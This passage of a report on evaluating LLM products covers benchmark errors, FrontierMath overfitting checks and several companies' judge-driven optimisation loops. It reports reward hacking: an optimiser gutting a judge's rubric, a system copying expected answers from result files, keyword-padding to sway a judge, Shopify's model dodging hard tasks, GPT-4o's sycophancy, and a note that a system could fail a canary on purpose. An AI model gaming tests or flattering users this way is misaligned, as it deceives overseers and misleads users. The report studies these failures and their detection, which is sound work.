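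Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models' scores rose across the board after the correction, but their ranking stayed similar. As with ImageNet, the relative results were more reliable than the absolute ones. Comparing two models on the old scores would usually have led to the same conclusion, but those scores understated how much advanced maths the models could do.

Errors in the answer key account for a larger share of failures as a system improves. Suppose 20 of the support team's 400 expected answers are wrong, and the assistant fails all 20 by giving the correct answer. If it passes 60% of the other 380 cases, it will have 172 failures, 12% of them caused by the answer key. If it passes 95% of those cases, it will have 39 failures, just over half of them caused by the answer key. A team should therefore recheck its expected answers when scores get high, before working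 further on the remaining failures.

Strong models can also help find these errors. In January 2026, Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems, a faulty grader in one and a faulty problem statement in the other. Five models had answered the first problem correctly without receiving credit, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. On a set of 48 private problems, each mistake like this changes a score by about 2 percentage points.

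### Who can see the private problems

FrontierMath's developers do not all have the same access. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that most AI companies can see only 12 public problems, while OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, can see many more. In the first version, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division of the private problems as follows:

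| Set | Private problems | Problems OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1 to 3. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that many contributing mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and when it first did so, it did not explain who could see the problems. In a comment in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Outsiders could not directly check whether OpenAI kept to it, so the problems that Epoch withheld were the better safeguard.

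Epoch runs its own evaluations, but whoever hosts the model receives the questions and could keep a copy. When Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, it ran the model through another company, Fireworks, for data security. A product team has the same problem each time it sends holdout questions to an outside model provider, and should check how the provider stores and uses them.

The held-out problems allow a check for overfitting. The table shows the percentage of problems that two OpenAI models solved, as Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch's report on GPT-5.4 gave them:

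| Model and set | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held out the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch said GPT-5.2 Pro's result showed no evidence of overfitting, and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But this check is weak because only 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had withheld solutions. The 10-point difference there has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is consistent with anything from no overfitting to a lot.

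The two groups may also differ in difficulty. Both models did much better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen, which suggests those problems were easier. This could have hidden some benefit from access to the others. A fairer check would include a model from a company that had seen none of the private problems. If that model also scored 10 points higher on the 237 Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, the difference would probably come from difficulty. The scores predate the June correction, and the errors may not have been evenly spread between the groups.

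ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, shows why hiding the problems is not enough. Its organisers kept 100 tasks private and released only the scores. By 2024, they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 equally good systems each had a true pass rate of 50% and independent results, the best would score about 69%. Real entries differ in quality and share many mistakes, so this figure doesn't estimate the actual inflation, but it shows how much luck can raise the top score on such a small set, even if nobody sees the tasks.

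### What applies to a company's own holdout

The Kaggle and ImageNet studies are good evidence that people can reuse a large test set many times and still make real progress. They give less reason to worry that checking a holdout a few times will ruin it. But they don't show that checking a 400-case holdout 50 times is safe, because the Kaggle competitions with the clearest results had thousands of cases or more.

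Kaggle contestants also have a reason to avoid overfitting, since the private score decides who wins. This incentive is missing when an LLM optimiser receives only the public score. A team can recreate part of this protection by reserving a final set of cases for release decisions. Competing teams also start from different ideas, while a company's loop may build each version on the previous one and carry forward choices that scored well by chance.

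Public benchmarks mostly have answers that a program can check, but experts still made serious mistakes in the coding and maths tests. A support team's expected answers may be simpler, but questions about tone or helpfulness leave more room for disagreement. The Kaggle and ImageNet results provide no evidence about biased LLM judges, because those benchmarks did not use LLM judges.

A benchmark can be useful if it ranks models correctly, even when every score is 10 points too low. But a company deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know whether it gives too many wrong answers, and whether it makes rare mistakes that may matter more than the average, such as promising refunds to the wrong customers. The company can't learn either from a stable ranking, so it still needs fresh, correctly labelled cases from its own customers.

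## Reports from production loops

Public benchmarks rarely combine an LLM judge, a small test set and real customers, as a company's own loop does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a loop. It covers several months of automated prompt optimisation for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. OpenAI, Shopify, Dropbox and Instacart have published shorter accounts of their own products.

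### How PROCTOR divides the work

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, splits the loop between several LLM agents so that none of them can both propose a change and apply it. One turn goes like this:

1. A critic reads the failed development cases and diagnoses the cause.
2. An optimiser drafts a small edit to the prompt.
3. An orchestrator, the only agent with access to files and tools, checks the edit against fixed rules.
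4. A teacher reads the edit and judges whether it would help with other cases.
5. The orchestrator applies the edit, reruns the development cases, and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

The rules in step 3 normally reject an edit if it adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the system to open files or run commands, or alters the required output format. The teacher can't overrule a rejection, because an LLM, unlike a fixed rule, might be swayed by a well-written edit.

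The rules catch only problems that someone thought to write down, and the optimiser can still learn to get the teacher's approval without making better edits. It gets up to three attempts at each edit and keeps a record of the teacher's earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only have been adjusted to get the teacher's approval.

Wahi ran about fifty iterations across ten test suites. Nine suites cover contracts and compliance, with 9 to 100 cases each. In the tenth, a judge rates 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. Wahi reports eleven failure modes, although the catalogue has twelve numbered entries. The failures fall into four groups: judge bias, faulty scoring software, wrong labels and reward hacking.

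### A broken prompt that won

In an early version of the loop that tunes the code judge, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings in it, and the scoring software silently filled in 3 out of 5 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop chose the broken prompt. A human audit found the mistake.

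A constant score can have a lower average error than a useful judge. Suppose people rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the directories exactly as people do, but its average error is 1 point. Giving every directory a 3 would reduce the average error to 0.5 points without ranking them at all.

Dropbox avoids this problem by counting an unreadable response as completely wrong. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes this rule for the judge that rates search results for the company's Dash assistant. When Gemma 3 12B, a small model, was the judge, 358 of its 856 responses were unreadable. After an optimiser rewrote the prompt under this rule, 9 were.

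Wahi's software also made the opposite mistake. After one edit, the system returned its findings as a list, and the scoring script crashed because it expected a different format. The answers were correct, but a crash could give the edit a score of zero and cause the loop to undo it.

Wrong labels did more lasting damage. A program converted reviewers' feedback into expected answers, but it marked a clause as acceptable whenever the record lacked a particular phrase, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. In one case, the system correctly flagged an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the loop counted this as an error and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. More human review of the same kind would not have helped, because the reviewer had been right. A team can catch such faults by comparing a few expected answers with the reviewers'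 original comments.

### Copied answers and the canary

In some early runs, the system could open a folder containing results from previous tests, and it copied the expected answer to each case from those files. On a suite of 47 contract cases, it scored 100%. After Wahi deleted the files and removed the system's tools, it scored 68.1%, or 32 of 47. The same happened on five other suites, where scores after these changes ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

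The clean scores may be slightly too low. In one clean run, four cases timed out because the prompt included an instruction to read a file that the system could no longer open without the removed tools.

A badly written test case exposed the copying. Its expected answer treated the full stop in a standard opening sentence as a fatal violation. No honest review of the contract would do that, yet the system passed the test. Wahi now recommends planting such cases deliberately. He calls them canaries, after the security decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. A perfect score on a suite that contains a canary triggers an audit.

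For the support assistant, a canary could be a question whose expected answer is a random code that appears nowhere in the help pages. The team should investigate whenever the assistant passes the canary, even if its overall score is below 100%, because it may have copied only some of the answers. The team should also hide the canary from the optimiser, which might otherwise write a rule to pass it.

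Canaries take little effort to use, but they mainly detect leaked answers and miss most judge biases. Wahi also notes that a system could escape detection by failing the canary on purpose.

### Keywords and misplaced praise

The optimiser could also raise the score without seeing any answers. In the compliance suites, a judge compares the system's explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain terms, so it made the system start every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding violations.

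Wahi gives no counts for these percentages. The two percentages can't both come from one set of fewer than 65 cases, and each compliance suite has at most 19, so they may cover different cases. This makes the size of the jump uncertain. Precision exposed the problem because it measured something other than the wording of the explanations.

The judges also made serious mistakes without any pressure from an optimiser. The code judge gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although it never released memory and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. The judge praised another program's error handling as defensive, although the program silently discarded every error. In a contract suite, the system flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead. Wahi chose these examples, so they can't show how often such mistakes occur.

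### Six rounds of tuning the judge

Wahi tried to improve the code judge by changing its prompt. The table converts the published agreement rates into numbers of directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
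| 5 | Score caps for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 28 | 0.57 |

In round 6, the judge had to write its explanation before its score, so it could no longer choose a score and then justify it. Wahi concludes that changing the output order worked and that rewriting the rubric had little effect.

The change is easy to make and sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The judge matched five more directories than in round 5 and three more than with the original rubric. Even if no directory got worse between the last two rounds, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The fall in average error supports Wahi's conclusion, but each round was run only once. The broader claim that rewriting a rubric doesn't help also conflicts with Kleinkop and colleagues' experiments, where optimisers often reduced a judge's error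 by rewriting its prompt.

The reference scores are another weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers', on average, and used it to score the other 39. Most of the table therefore measures how well one model agrees with another. Wahi argues against treating an LLM as the authority, but admits that this method does so.

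The same weakness affects the paper's example of an overfitted judge. After tuning on a subset of 15 directories, the judge matched human scores on 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the scores on all 54. If the subset is the one the engineers scored, which seems likely, the judge matched about 16 of the other 39 (41%). The drop could come from overfitting, errors in the model's scores, or both. Wahi could begin to separate these causes if engineers scored another 20 directories.

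### The frozen holdout and the 13 interventions

PROCTOR sets aside a holdout before the first edit and keeps the same cases throughout a run. The orchestrator raises a warning if the development score rises but the holdout score does not.

Wahi's main evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases comes from the contract-redlining suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 development cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 holdout cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence.

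A gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases amounts to only two cases. If two results changed at random, both would be improvements a quarter of the time. The suite's judge also scored both sets, so the gain could come from edits that suited the judge without improving the work. The holdout was also larger than usual. PROCTOR's published settings limit holdouts to eight cases and omit them for suites with fewer than 20. Seven of the ten suites are that small, so under these settings they had no holdout.

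Wahi also reports that the automatic checks made 13 interventions, each of which stopped a harmful or corrupted change. The paper's own details support this for only some of them:

| Intervention | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after an edit | 6 | The loop undid the edit, as most loops would |
| An edit told the system to read files or run commands | 3 | A fixed rule rejected the edit |
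| An edit added too many examples | 2 | The optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the rule did |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | The loop had promoted the prompt, and only a human audit caught it |
| The system passed an impossible case | 1 | A badly written case exposed the copying by accident |

The six edits in the first row show the value of retesting. All had passed the fixed rules and the teacher's review, yet one cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But an ordinary acceptance rule would also have rejected them. The two excess-example rejections came from inconsistent instructions. The placeholder should not count as an automatic rejection, because Wahi elsewhere attributes its discovery to a human audit. The three rejections in the second row are therefore the best evidence for the new rules, but nobody measured whether those edits would have done any harm.

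Wahi is the paper's only author. Every agent and judge came from one model family, and Wahi did not compare the loop with a similar one that lacked the safeguards. The company's code and data are not public, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. The paper is convincing evidence that these failures can happen in commercial use, but much weaker evidence that PROCTOR prevents them.

### The GPT-4o update

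OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind came from training a model, but the decision to release it resembled the last step of a prompt loop. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

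Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behaviour:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on stored prompts | Generally good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which compared versions with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers, who talked to the model before launch | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem |

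OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the testers' vague doubts because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

The A/B test used real people, but it was not independent of the training, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the same kind of rating had helped train the model. Testing the model on new users was like using a fresh holdout with the same biased judge. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

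Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLMs, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its testers. This fits the company's account, but it is easier to see in hindsight that the testers were right. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about a model that turned out to be fine. If they have doubts about most releases, a company can't delay every one.

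It is better to turn a vague doubt into a test. OpenAI could have tested the suspected problem directly with conversations where the user was wrong, angry or about to do something rash. People would have compared the old and new models' replies without being told which model was which.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let users try models early. It announced these changes on 2 May, a week after the release, so the account can't show whether they worked.

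### Shopify's judges and merchants

Shopify's Sidekick is an assistant for people who run online shops. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* (Shopify, August 2025) reports that at least three product experts label each conversation in the reference set, which uses real conversations instead of invented examples. Shopify rewrote its LLM judges' prompts until their agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, rose from 0.02 to 0.61. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.69.

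Shopify also tests whether a judge can substitute for a human rater. For each conversation, it randomly replaces the judge in a group of raters with a person. If it is hard to tell which of the two is in the group, Shopify considers the judge trustworthy.

When Shopify used its judges as part of the reward for training a model, the model learned to exploit them. It avoided hard tasks by explaining why it couldn't help, and it misused customer tags as a general-purpose filter. For example, when a merchant asked for customers whose status was enabled, the model searched for a tag containing "enabled" instead of using the account-status field. The judges had agreed closely with experts on ordinary conversations, but that agreement had not shown how they would score these shortcuts.

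Shopify does not explain how it first noticed the problem. It updated the judges and the programs that check syntax, which raised the judges' average correlation from 0.66 to 0.75 and the syntax checks' accuracy from about 93% to 99%. After these repairs, the model's conversations were as good as those of an earlier version trained on examples, so Shopify reported no improvement from this training over the simpler method.

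In a later post, Shopify describes a different failure in a part of Sidekick that builds automated workflows from a merchant's request. The company trained its own model for this task. The model matched the existing agent on 300 handmade test examples, so Shopify tried it on 1% of traffic. Merchants switched on the new model's workflows 35% less often than the existing agent's.

Many merchants wanted to edit an existing workflow, set up emails or use another company's software, but the test examples did not include these requests. A better judge would therefore not have revealed the gap. Because the trial was limited to 1% of traffic, few merchants encountered the weaker model.

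Shopify then collected human labels on hundreds of conversations, tuned a new judge to match them, and used it to find weak areas. Email workflows caused 25% of the failures and unusual conditions another 16%. The company added training examples for these and says it closed the gap in two weeks. It gives no agreement rate for the new judge.

The current loop retrains the model every week. It selects conversations in which the merchant switched on the workflow, and the judge scores them. High-scoring conversations go directly into the training data, and only low-scoring ones go to review. This saves work but, like any review of failures alone, misses bad workflows that the merchant switches on and the judge scores highly. The activation rate is also a less independent check than it was during the first trial, because the loop now uses activation to select training data.

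### Dropbox's chain of judges

Dropbox has published several accounts of how it tests Dash, which searches a company's files and answers questions about them. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025) explain in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* that people label a sample of outputs every few weeks. The team then adjusts the LLM judge if its scores have moved away from the human labels. Engineers also review 5% to 10% of the test cases before each release.

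Each proposed change must pass a test of about 150 queries. Missing citations or slow responses can block the change, but the judge's scores for tone and writing quality only appear on a dashboard. Like PROCTOR, this setup gives the most weight to the clearest checks. Kulkarni and colleagues report that the tests caught faults that used to reach a later stage of development, and that changing a single word in a prompt could badly reduce citation accuracy. They don't say how often the judge agreed with people.

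Dropbox also uses search behaviour to decide what people should label, but only in small internal datasets that contain no customer data. *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* (Meyerzon, 2026) describes sending reviewers the cases where clicks contradict the judge, such as when users open a document it rated irrelevant. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but the judge's error rate on these cases is probably much higher than its overall rate.

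Some errors came from missing knowledge. At Dropbox, "diet sprite" is the name of a performance-management tool, so a judge that takes it to mean a soft drink will rate the right documents as irrelevant. Dropbox gave its judge search tools to look up such terms. Adding more judges would not have fixed this error, since they would not have known the term either.

When Dropbox moved its search judge to a cheaper model, Wang and Meyerzon used an optimiser to rewrite the prompt. Their error measure fell from 8.83 to 4.86, where zero is perfect agreement with people. If 100 is the largest possible disagreement, the typical error on the five-point scale fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9.

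The optimiser found some shortcuts. It copied usernames and phrases from the training examples into the prompt, which improved the score on those examples but not on others. It also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon added instructions that forbade both. They don't say whether the final error of 4.86 was measured on cases the optimiser had never used.

In June 2026, Dropbox reported that it had next used its judges to improve the assistant (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026, *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*). It first calibrated the judges with human labels, then used an optimiser to rewrite the assistant's prompt to score better with those judges on past conversations. After the release, incomplete answers fell by 26%, and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%.

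These are the largest improvements to a finished product in the Dropbox reports, but they may overstate the real gain. Jumani and Meyerzon give no agreement rates for the judges and describe no separate holdout. Dropbox also seems to have used the same judges to guide the changes and to measure the improvement. The new answers were 9.8% shorter on average, which makes a simple bias toward longer answers less likely. A blind human comparison of old and new answers would test whether the new ones were better.

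### Instacart's support chatbot

Instacart's loop is the closest to the support assistant's. Wu describes it in *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (June 2025). The judge answers yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot understood the request and gave correct information.

Instacart compared three ways to produce these answers. In the first, one LLM judged the conversation. In the second, it judged the conversation and then reconsidered. In the third, one LLM criticised the chatbot as a customer would, another defended it, and a third read both arguments and decided. Wu reports that this debate worked best on simple criteria, but gives no figures for the other methods. Wahi has proposed a similar arrangement for PROCTOR but has not tested it.

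At Instacart, people rated selected chatbot conversations using the same questions as the LLM judge, and the company revised the criteria and prompts when their answers differed from the judge's. After several rounds, the judge's accuracy was nearly perfect on simple questions, such as whether the chatbot was polite, and over 90% on questions that required knowledge of the business. For example, Instacart's shoppers pay with company cards, so a customer's own payment method is irrelevant when a shopper's card is declined.

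Wu does not report the judge's accuracy before these revisions. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a judge that accepted every conversation would have done.

Instacart's judge remained stricter than people about long answers. The company stopped trying to fix this and kept the score only to detect large changes. This is a reasonable use of a biased judge, because a steady bias doesn't hide a sudden change. Letting an optimiser raise that score would be riskier, since it could do so by making the answers too short.

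In one example Wu gives, a customer asked for a representative, then changed their mind and told the chatbot to continue where they had left off. The chatbot repeated its previous message. The judge flagged this, and Instacart changed the chatbot to handle such requests better.

### What exposed each failure

The reports name several ways of finding a failure, and most of them relied on something other than the score that was being optimised:

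| Failure | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| PROCTOR's placeholder rubric | A human audit |
| PROCTOR's copied answers | An impossible test case |
| PROCTOR's keyword trick | A separate measure of precision |
| PROCTOR's overfitted judge | Cases outside the tuning subset |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Testers' doubts, then monitoring after release |
| Shopify's incomplete workflow tests | Merchants' behaviour in a small trial |
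| Dropbox's copied phrases | Poor results beyond the training examples |
| Instacart's repeated message | The usual judge |

None of the companies reports that a rotated judge found a failure. This is only weak evidence against rotation, because none of them describes rotating judges on a schedule. Human review appears often in the reports partly because most of the companies use it.

Publication bias also makes it impossible to estimate success rates from these reports. Suppose 100 companies start regular human audits, ten catch a serious fault, and only those ten write about it. Readers will see ten successes out of ten, although the audits found a serious fault at only 10% of the companies. The other 90 may have had sound systems, or their audits may have missed the faults.

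Shopify's and Dropbox's posts advertise the companies' products, and some also recruit engineers, so they tend to describe problems the company has already solved. Wahi argues for stronger safeguards and so concentrates on failures. Another team can't use PROCTOR's 13 interventions in about fifty iterations to predict how often its own loop will fail, and Wahi warns against using the catalogue to estimate how common each failure is.

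OpenAI's account is unusual because it describes a failure that reached the public, but users had already noticed that failure. If an optimiser produces a failure that the judge, the reviewers and the customers all miss, the company won't know there is anything to report.

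## What teams report doing, and what the safeguards cost

Few companies publish an account of their evaluation loop. Surveys and interviews also cover teams that never write one, but they mostly record what people say they do, not whether those practices work.

### What practitioners say they do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of agents, LLM systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. They recruited respondents through a Berkeley summit and online course, a developers' meetup and professional networks. Their main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot.

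Only 31 people answered the evaluation question, about what made them confident that their system consistently produced high-quality outputs. About 74% chose some form of human checking, but with so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 86%, even if the sample were random. The category is also broad, because it includes users who check citations as well as experts who review outputs. The paper's abstract says these teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods and were not asked which mattered most.

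Two other sources give comparable figures:

| Source | Who answered | Human review | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 31 people with deployed or pilot agents | 74% | 52% |
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviewees | 15 of 19, expert evaluation | 3 of 19 |
| LangChain, a vendor | Survey of over 1,300 people | 60% | 53% |

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed people, including designers and marketers, from a wide range of organisations between February and May 2025. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged it by feel. Many collected evaluation results but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. The paper also cites a study of Microsoft teams, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

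LangChain sells tools for building and testing agents, so respondents to its *State of Agent Engineering* survey may take more interest in evaluation than most. Clawson's *Everyone Says "Agent" Now. What Actually Changed in a Year?* dates the survey to November and December 2025. The percentages in the table seem to cover only organisations that run evaluations. According to KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview*, 89% of respondents could observe what their agents did, but only 52.4% tested them offline.

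Holdouts are probably much rarer than human review. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark, defined in the paper as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, so at most five could have had a holdout of that kind. Only 9% of 53 respondents used automated prompt optimisation. In most of these loops the optimiser was a person, who tries fewer versions than a program and so has fewer chances to exploit the judge. These figures are about a year old and may have risen since.

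### What a "yes" leaves out

Teams that say they use human review may read 200 random answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, or only glance at a few complaints. Pan and colleagues did not ask how often people reviewed outputs, whether anyone hid test cases from the developers, or whether a check had ever stopped a bad release. Two teams they interviewed sent low-confidence answers to experts and also sampled some high-confidence ones at random, which gave them a chance of finding mistakes among those too.

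Galileo's *The State of Eval Engineering Report* (2026), another vendor survey, claims that "elite" teams report more problems than others. Those teams may have worse systems or may check more thoroughly, so the number of reported problems is not conclusive evidence either.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) measured what reviewers add in production. For one agent, a judge alone was right about whether the agent had completed its task in 75.6% of cases, people alone in 67.9%, and the two together in 82.1%. The published rates fit a sample of 78 cases, 26 of them completed, although a multiple of those numbers would fit too. On that reading, these are the raw counts:

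| Who decided | Completed tasks recognised, of 26 | Failures wrongly accepted, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14 | 7 |
| People alone | 19 | 18 |
| Both together | 20 | 8 |

Adding human reviewers to the judge kept six good results from being rejected but caught no more failures overall. Human reviewers alone accepted more than a third of the failures. This is one small comparison without confidence intervals, so it can't show that human review generally fails to catch bad outputs, but it does show why readers can infer little about the false-positive rate from a team's statement that it uses human review.

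### What the published guides recommend

Husain and Shankar, who teach evaluation to engineers, answer common questions in *AI Evals*. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, describe Google software that lets a coding agent run an evaluation loop. Both guides prefer real customer conversations to invented ones, and a narrow measure of one fault to a general quality score. They differ on most of the details that determine cost:

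| | Husain and Shankar | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who may grade | A judge that matches human labels, even on the same model as the system | Anything except whatever proposed the fix |
| Human labels | 100 to 200 for each type of failure | No number |
| Human review | At least 100 fresh conversations every 2 to 4 weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between | No schedule, but continuous automatic monitoring |
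| Test cases | 40% to 45% of labels kept for one final test | In the main example, the same cases before and after the fix |

Husain and Shankar warn that their advice is opinion, not universal truth. They cite research for the claim that people's criteria change as they read outputs, and Shankar's own study of nine practitioners supports it. Their label counts and review schedule come from experience.

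The schedule is better for discovering problems than for measuring rates precisely. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects 3% of all conversations, but it measures a pass rate of 77% only to within about 8 percentage points. The 30 to 50 failing examples recommended for the judge's final test would measure a false-positive rate of 30% only to within 13 to 16 points.

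Melnyk and Dai argue for separating the grader from the optimiser because an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the metric. Their evidence is two worked examples, neither of which tests an optimiser that grades itself. In the first, a travel assistant ignored customers' changes of plan in 21% of simulated conversations, and in 5% after three sentences were added to its instructions. The test had only 25 conversations, so the improvement amounts to about three. A person approved the plan and a separate service did the scoring, but the coding agent that proposed the fix had also written the rubric for this measure, and an optimiser that writes the rubric can still make its own work look good. In the second example, with an extra paragraph in its instructions, a software-bug assistant went from listing the tools it had used in 0% of responses to listing them in 96%, across 15 cases.

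Melnyk and Dai also advise trusting the difference between two runs' scores more than either score alone, which is safe only if the judge's errors are the same for both versions.

The guides differ on how many people should label each output. Husain and Shankar recommend one expert for most small and medium-sized companies. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports using three analysts and a majority vote, then splitting the labelled cases 40/30/30 into training, validation and test sets. Three labellers cost three times as much as one, but a single labeller's mistakes can noticeably distort the measured error rate.

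### A budget for one year

Suppose the support assistant gives 50,000 answers a month and the team releases a new version every month. The optimiser tries 500 prompts a year on 100 development questions. Reviewers take five minutes per answer and cost an assumed $40 an hour, including overheads.

At about five minutes per answer, the 1,400-answer audit that measures the judge's false-positive rate takes about 117 hours of reading if one person reads each answer and 233 if two do. The team runs this audit for one release a year. For the other eleven, it reads a 273-answer sample, which measures the pass rate to within 5 points.

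It also needs a holdout of 400 questions whose answers a script can check. If each question takes 15 minutes to write and verify, one set takes 100 hours. Testing twelve releases and three rejected candidates means using a holdout 15 times, which requires three sets if each can be used five times.

| Work | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One full audit, two readers | 233 | $9,300 |
| Eleven release samples, two readers | 501 | $20,000 |
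| Three holdouts | 300 | $12,000 |
| Total | 1,034 | $41,400 |

This is a little over half of one full-time job, not counting the time to settle disagreements. If people also had to label every holdout answer, the labeling would add 1,000 hours over the 15 looks. It is therefore better to fill the holdout with questions a script can check and use reviewers for fresh answers.

Husain and Shankar's schedule takes less time, requiring about 1,700 to 3,100 readings a year, or 140 to 260 hours at the same pace with one expert. The other schedule takes longer because it measures error rates as well as finding faults. Husain and Shankar's projects still spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, but that includes understanding failures that the team then fixes.

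Judge calls cost much less. The figures that Commey cites, $10 to $50 per thousand outputs, put one call at about 3 cents:

| Arrangement | Calls a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, or several in a round-robin | 50,000 | $1,500 |
| One judge, replaced every quarter | 50,800 | $1,520 |
| One judge, with two others retesting the 100 edits it accepts | 70,000 | $2,100 |
| Panel of three | 150,000 | $4,500 |

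An audit judge that scores 100 answers from each of the 15 release candidates adds only $45. Replacing a judge every quarter also takes labour. If the old and new judges disagree on 26 stored answers at each handover, two people need about 17 hours a year to read them, which costs around $690. The team must also adapt its judge prompt to each new model. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and evaluations became so closely tied to one model's behaviour that some teams kept old models running alongside new ones.

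The extra $3,000 for a panel would pay for 75 hours of human review, enough for two people to read 450 more answers. The review is probably a better use of the money if the judges share most of their errors. Husain and Shankar advise building one judge for each type of failure. This also multiplies the number of calls, but it lacks the benefit of a panel because no judge checks another's verdict.

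### Where the compute goes

The price per call may not show how much text a system processes. Wahi recorded the number of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, used in one run of PROCTOR on 100 contract cases. Diagnosing the failures, drafting an edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, or about 0.03% of the total. Running the evaluation took about 45 million, or 450,000 per case.

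At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the edit costs 1.5 cents and evaluating it costs $45. Five hundred evaluations would cost $22,500, more than any item in the labour budget. The 45 million tokens include the system's own work as well as the judging, so a panel would not triple the cost.

Wahi recommends running the cheapest checks first. A fixed rule costs almost nothing, a review by another LLM uses on the order of 10,000 tokens, and a full retest uses tens of millions. If rules rejected one edit in five before the retest, they would save $4,500 a year in this example. No check was triggered on the run Wahi measured, so the savings depend on how often the optimiser proposes an edit that a rule can catch. The token counts come from only one run.

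### Delay, withheld cases and false alarms
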